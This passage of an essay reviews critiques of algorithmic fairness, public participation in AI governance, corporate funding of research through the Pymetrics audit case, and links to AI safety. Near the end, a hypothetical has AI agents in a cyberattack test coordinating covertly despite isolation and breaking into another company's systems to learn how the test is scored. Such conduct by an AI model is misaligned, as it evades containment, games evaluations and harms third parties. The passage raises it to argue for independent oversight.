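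Selbst and colleagues name five traps that follow from this habit. One is portability, the assumption that a tool designed for one social setting will work properly in another. Their criticism of this assumption and their warning that the best solution may not involve technology are both close to Katell and co-authors' argument for situated methods. But Selbst and colleagues write mainly for designers, whom they advise to focus on process and to include people and institutions in what they model. Katell and co-authors wanted people outside the design team to be able to question the team and refuse what it made.

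Narayanan goes further in criticising the field and argues that fairness is a property of a whole organisation and how it treats people, so it may be a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair. Narayanan calls work on an algorithm's fairness "a bandage for a bandage" when the algorithm distracts people from a broken institution. Katell and co-authors would agree with much of this, but Narayanan worries more about people's rights once a system is running, such as the right to an explanation and an appeal, than about consulting them during its design. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse families of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. A public meeting before the launch might have helped those families, but each of them also needed a way to contest the accusation.

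Gosciak and colleagues look to urban planning for a way to combine technical and public judgement. After the Second World War, American planners who trusted models and measurable targets cleared whole neighbourhoods and displaced poor residents, many of them people of colour. Gosciak and colleagues think fairness is a "wicked problem" of the kind planners face, where people reasonably disagree about what the problem is and no formula can settle it. They advise data scientists to reflect on their choices as they work, share accounts of what happened in practice, hold public meetings and look for creative compromises.

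Gosciak and colleagues share Katell and co-authors' belief that these are political decisions, but they want a different kind of participation. The Seattle team designed its materials with a few partner organisations, whereas Gosciak and colleagues prefer open meetings where people with opposed interests argue about values. They hope that good listening and negotiation can produce agreement. Their proposal is theoretical, though they apply it to mortgage lending, school choice and activism against the killing of women. It would leave much of the work to practitioners, and residents might doubt that a meeting organised by a system's developers could end in a decision to abandon the system.

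In the 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism*, Green asks data scientists to judge a system by its effects in the world. Green told Hendrix that an algorithm can meet accuracy and fairness metrics and still fail because its users misunderstand it or do not want the information. This fits Katell and co-authors' emphasis on place, although Green still sees a constructive role for people who build algorithms.

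Some of the work can be done once and shared. A laboratory can measure how a face recognition product performs on a standard set of photographs, and a city can then test it with its own cameras, match threshold and watchlist. Residents still have to consider whom the police want to find, and why. General guidance can help them. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) offers guidance on investigating and challenging state automation and, unlike the Seattle questionnaire, is not tied to one city's laws.

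The EU's AI Act will test another combination, a general duty that organisations must apply to their own circumstances. From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. Rijo describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. It uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights, so a good result for privacy cannot cancel out discrimination. The method comes from Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an expert note that has a section on participation but no official force. Under the Act itself, the organisation that wants to use the system carries out the assessment, and the people affected have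 no vote on the result.

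## Company influence, public participation and AI safety

An organisation that assesses its own system has a conflict of interest. In their 2022 paper, Young and colleagues argue that fairness research has a similar problem because technology companies fund so much of it. They call this corporate capture, meaning that companies gain influence over the research and rules that should hold them to account.

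Katell and his co-authors had previously written mostly about how to examine a system and whom to involve, but in this paper they asked who pays for the examination and who chooses its questions. They criticized FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, which had published their Seattle work two years earlier.

### What funding does to research

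The best evidence comes from medicine, where reviewers have compared many studies according to who funded them. Young and colleagues cite reviews showing that company-sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor, and that favourable results become more common as industry's share of funding rises. Two studies of medical societies' annual meetings found that every industry-sponsored contribution was favourable.

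The sponsored trials were often well conducted. A company can get the results it wants without faking anything, by publishing its successes, withholding its failures and interpreting unclear findings generously. Tobacco companies paid for research on heredity and cancer, and their lawyers cited it as independent evidence that the cause of lung disease was uncertain.

There is less evidence about computing than about medicine. Most AI ethics researchers at leading US computer science departments have received money from large technology companies. FAccT's sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable foundations, and at least nine members of its steering committee listed technology companies as their employers. Companies therefore had the opportunity to influence the field, but Young and colleagues have no equivalent of the medical reviews to show how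 often companies did so. They rely instead on a detailed case.

### The Pymetrics audit

Pymetrics was an American start-up whose software screened job applicants. Applicants played short online games, and a model recommended those who played like the employer's successful staff. The company promised that every model would pass the four-fifths rule before an employer used it.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how a team from Northeastern University tested that promise. The auditors read the source code and found that it applied the rule correctly and did not use race or sex to score applicants. They also fed it manipulated staff data, but could not get a biased model past the checks. The software did not stop employees from skipping the checks, so Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data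 scientist. The auditors thought this was reasonable protection and passed the company.

Young and colleagues object that Pymetrics paid for the audit and limited its scope. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Wilson, who led the audit, sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues think the conference's approval helped the company do this, although the company article they cite is dated May 2020, before the audit.

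The auditors had anticipated much of this criticism. They disclosed the funding and the limits of the audit, and put the contract and budget online. Pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors, and did so before it saw the findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and could publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. They defended taking the money by arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing.

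These safeguards did more to protect the audit's findings than its scope. The auditors agreed in advance not to challenge the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predicted job performance or review the company's annual checks on models already in use. The contract provided only for a report to Pymetrics' clients, and after the audit the two sides agreed to write the conference paper. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted it if Pymetrics had failed. Medical reviewers worry about this kind of selective publication, though whether it would have happened here is a guess.

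Young and colleagues had a connection of their own to disclose. They knew the founder of Parity, a competitor of Pymetrics.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later showed how much the choice of questions mattered. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. But combined figures can hide discrimination. Software that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend equal numbers of men and women.

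When the researchers tested each position separately, about 11% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software turned down 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. No single employer's figures could reveal this harm.

This does not prove the 2021 audit wrong. Wilson and colleagues checked how Pymetrics tested its models before use, on a group of past players. They warned that this group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, and relied on the company's later checks, which they did not audit, to catch any problem.

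Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with Pymetrics gave the company no power to veto their findings, an arrangement they describe as consistent with Young, Katell and Krafft's recommendations. During a 30-day review, the company could remove only confidential information. But the researchers still needed Pymetrics to hand over the data voluntarily, and they worry that results like theirs will make other companies less willing to do so. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* similarly argues that audits will not produce accountability on their own, and calls for standards that regulators enforce.

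The episode supports both sides of the earlier argument about measurement. The company's influence over the first audit left important questions unasked, and answering some of them required a fairness metric applied by people who were free to choose what to examine.

### Demands on FAccT and the case for open conflict

Young and colleagues called on the FAccT conference to lead the way towards a public registry of research funding. The registry would cover whole laboratories, departments and universities, because a student may not know who funds their lab. They also called for many more activists and advocates at the conference, perhaps a majority, and suggested paying some of them to explain what would make it worth attending. Finally, they wanted the conference to encourage open disagreement by holding formal debates and giving a central place to the critical sessions it had kept at the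 margins.

FAccT had already begun to change its disclosure rules. In 2021 it did not require full funding disclosures during peer review, so the reviewers of the Pymetrics paper may not have known who paid for the audit. In 2022 it introduced more detailed disclosures, with an optional section on what a funder or employer did at each stage of the research. Disclosure makes influence easier to see but does not remove it, and the published Pymetrics paper had also disclosed its funding.

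The demand for open disagreement comes from agonism, a theory of democracy that Young and colleagues take from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe argues that people with opposed interests will never fully agree about politics, and that an apparent consensus always excludes someone. She therefore thinks democracy should give opponents a place to argue openly, as adversaries who accept each other's right to be there. Young and colleagues think FAccT created a false consensus by publishing company-funded studies alongside criticism of companies and giving both the same approval.

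If a city consulted residents about face recognition, officials might ask how long police should keep the images and write a summary that balances the replies. In an agonistic forum, by contrast, opponents could argue that police should not have the technology at all and question the officials who want it. The record would show that the two sides still disagreed.

Agonism therefore lets people challenge the question as well as answer it. But someone still has to make a decision after the argument ends, and Young and colleagues do not say who should make it. In Seattle, the working group could object in public as strongly as it liked, but the council still had the vote.

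### Objections to participation

Young and colleagues also warn that a "seat at the table" is not enough if powerful people dominate the discussion and assume they know best. A tenants' group and a software company may both be included as "stakeholders", but the company still has more money, more lawyers and more information about its product.

The people who take part in community-based oversight may not speak for everyone affected. Neighbourhoods don't elect the directors of civil rights organisations to represent them, and the organisers in Seattle disagreed among themselves about priorities. A city that hears from one group may mistakenly believe it has heard from the whole community.

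Participation also takes time, and people with two jobs or young children have little to spare. The Seattle team paid its panellists, which helps, but payment from the company under discussion would create the same conflict of interest that Young and colleagues found in research.

Finally, a company can hold participatory workshops and publicise them without changing anything. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, note that critics call this "participation washing", and refer to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein placed consultation in the middle and regarded it as tokenism unless people had some assurance that their views would count.

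These objections are reasons to ask what participants had the power to change, but none of them justifies leaving decisions to companies and officials, who are no more representative of the people affected.

### An experiment in FAccT's own governance

Dudy and colleagues tried out large-scale participation within FAccT itself. At the 2025 conference in Athens, three pairs of attendees completed sentences such as "FAccT should…" and produced 33 statements. The researchers put these on Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass on each statement and add their own, but cannot reply directly to one another. Over the next five weeks, 128 people cast 4,531 votes. The researchers removed two unusable statements, which left 59 to analyse.

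Almost everyone who voted on the statement, 89%, agreed that FAccT should be open and welcoming. They were much less united about company money.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT should not have big corporate sponsors | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| FAccT should take only as much industry funding as it needs to operate | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| FAccT should rely less on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |

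At a meeting during the same conference, an attendee who raised concerns about corporate funding had received a standing ovation. The vote suggests that many FAccT members did not want the sponsors gone, and that few would give up help with the cost of attending to remove them. Anyone who saw the ovation might have concluded otherwise. This complicates the case for agonism, because a public confrontation can also create a false consensus if some people disagree only when they can do so anonymously.

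The result does not reliably measure what FAccT's members think. Dudy and colleagues could not tell whether the voters were representative, and one person could have voted several times from different devices. Only nine people came back to vote on newer statements, so the earliest ones received the most votes. The researchers also recruited through FAccT's mailing list and Slack channel, which would have reached few of the outsiders Young and colleagues wanted to bring in.

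The participants had little power over what happened next. The researchers wrote a report for FAccT's leaders, who had agreed to that format, but could not promise that the conference would act on it. This is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder, as Dudy and colleagues more or less accept when they call for "more empowering" forms of participation in future.

### Katell's work on governance and extreme risk

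At the Turing, Katell helped write advice for governments, and participation was a large part of it. The data justice project organised its guidance around six "pillars": power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. A government following this guidance would ask who controls a data project, who benefits from it and who can challenge it, as well as whether the data are accurate.

The 2022 human rights framework for the Council of Europe was more procedural. A project team would analyse the risks of a system in its setting, involve the people affected in proportion to those risks, and assess the system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would then have to show evidence that it had dealt with the problems. This gives affected people a regular place in the process, but the project team still runs it, so activists in Seattle could reasonably ask what would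 happen if they wanted the team to stop.

Katell wrote very little on extreme AI risk, such as the possibility that people lose control of a powerful system. His closest work is *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, an article on the most advanced AI systems by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, on which Katell is the seventh of 17 authors. Leslie and colleagues criticise the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and similar initiatives for describing a turning point in history and then producing voluntary commitments and non-binding codes. They think the discussion concentrated on unexpected capabilities and pre-release testing instead of deeper questions about who controls the technology, who sets its direction and who benefits. They propose treating AI as a "global public utility" under democratic control, with communities helping to set the agenda.

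The argument is that the concentration of power is a more basic problem than the harm advanced AI could do, though it doesn't rule out that this harm could be great. Katell signed it and so presumably agreed with its main points, but nobody can tell which of them came from Katell.

The other clue is the working title of Katell's book, "AI is Going to Destroy Us and Other Myths", which suggests that Katell doubted predictions of extinction. CIM's profile says only that the book would promote "clear-eyed thinking" about trends in technology, and the book does not appear to have been published. A provisional title is weak evidence of what Katell would have argued, especially about systems built after Katell died.

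Others have since made similar arguments. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) summarises a FAccT paper in which boyd and three co-authors warn that technical details can become "decoys" that draw attention away from the political and economic aims behind AI.

### Loss of control and the limits of community oversight

Safety researchers can agree that AI companies have too much power and still think this criticism leaves out a danger. If a government took over a powerful model and ran it democratically, the model could still deceive its operators or break out of a test. Someone would still have to work out how to make the model obey people, even after voters decided that it should.

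Suppose a company tests how well a large group of AI agents can attack computer systems, and tries to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and some break into another company's computers to learn how the test is scored.

A residents' panel could not discover those messages, and a public comment period would not help once an attack had begun. Preventing such an attack takes engineers who can isolate agents properly, notice when the isolation fails and shut the agents down quickly. Making results more accurate or more equal across groups would not help either, and the Seattle team did not design its toolkit for such failures.

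The company that the agents attacked during the test, and its customers, would have faced a risk they had not agreed to take. A public body that included such people could require companies to report failures promptly, let outsiders investigate, and show that their containment works before running dangerous evaluations. It could also refuse permission for some tests. The most important demand is for evidence from someone other than the manufacturer, and the Seattle questionnaire already includes a version of it.

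The Pymetrics case is also relevant to AI safety, although Young and colleagues were not writing about safety tests. Anyone reading an evaluation of a powerful model should want to know who paid for it, what the company put off limits and whether the evaluators could publish unfavorable results. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds significant overlap between groups that have clashed over which AI risks matter most. Independent evaluation is clearly one of their shared interests.

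It is harder to say which community should oversee a system that can reach computers anywhere. The people an escaped agent might harm don't share a council or a surveillance law, as Seattle's residents do. Data centres are a partial exception because each has to be built in a particular place. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against them. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* reports that the people financing and directing AI development are aware that this movement could shape national policy and have been spending more on politics. Residents who block a data centre may delay a company or force it to bargain, but it may build elsewhere, and the residents still cannot see what its models are doing.

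Communities may also have other priorities. The LessWrong version of the same post cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports this fall with some alarm. Katell and co-authors argue for listening to communities partly because of what people have learned from experience, such as what happens after a plate reader sends police to the wrong car. Hardly anyone has experience of an AI system escaping control, so residents have less to teach engineers about that danger. They still have as much right as anyone to decide what risks a company may impose on them.
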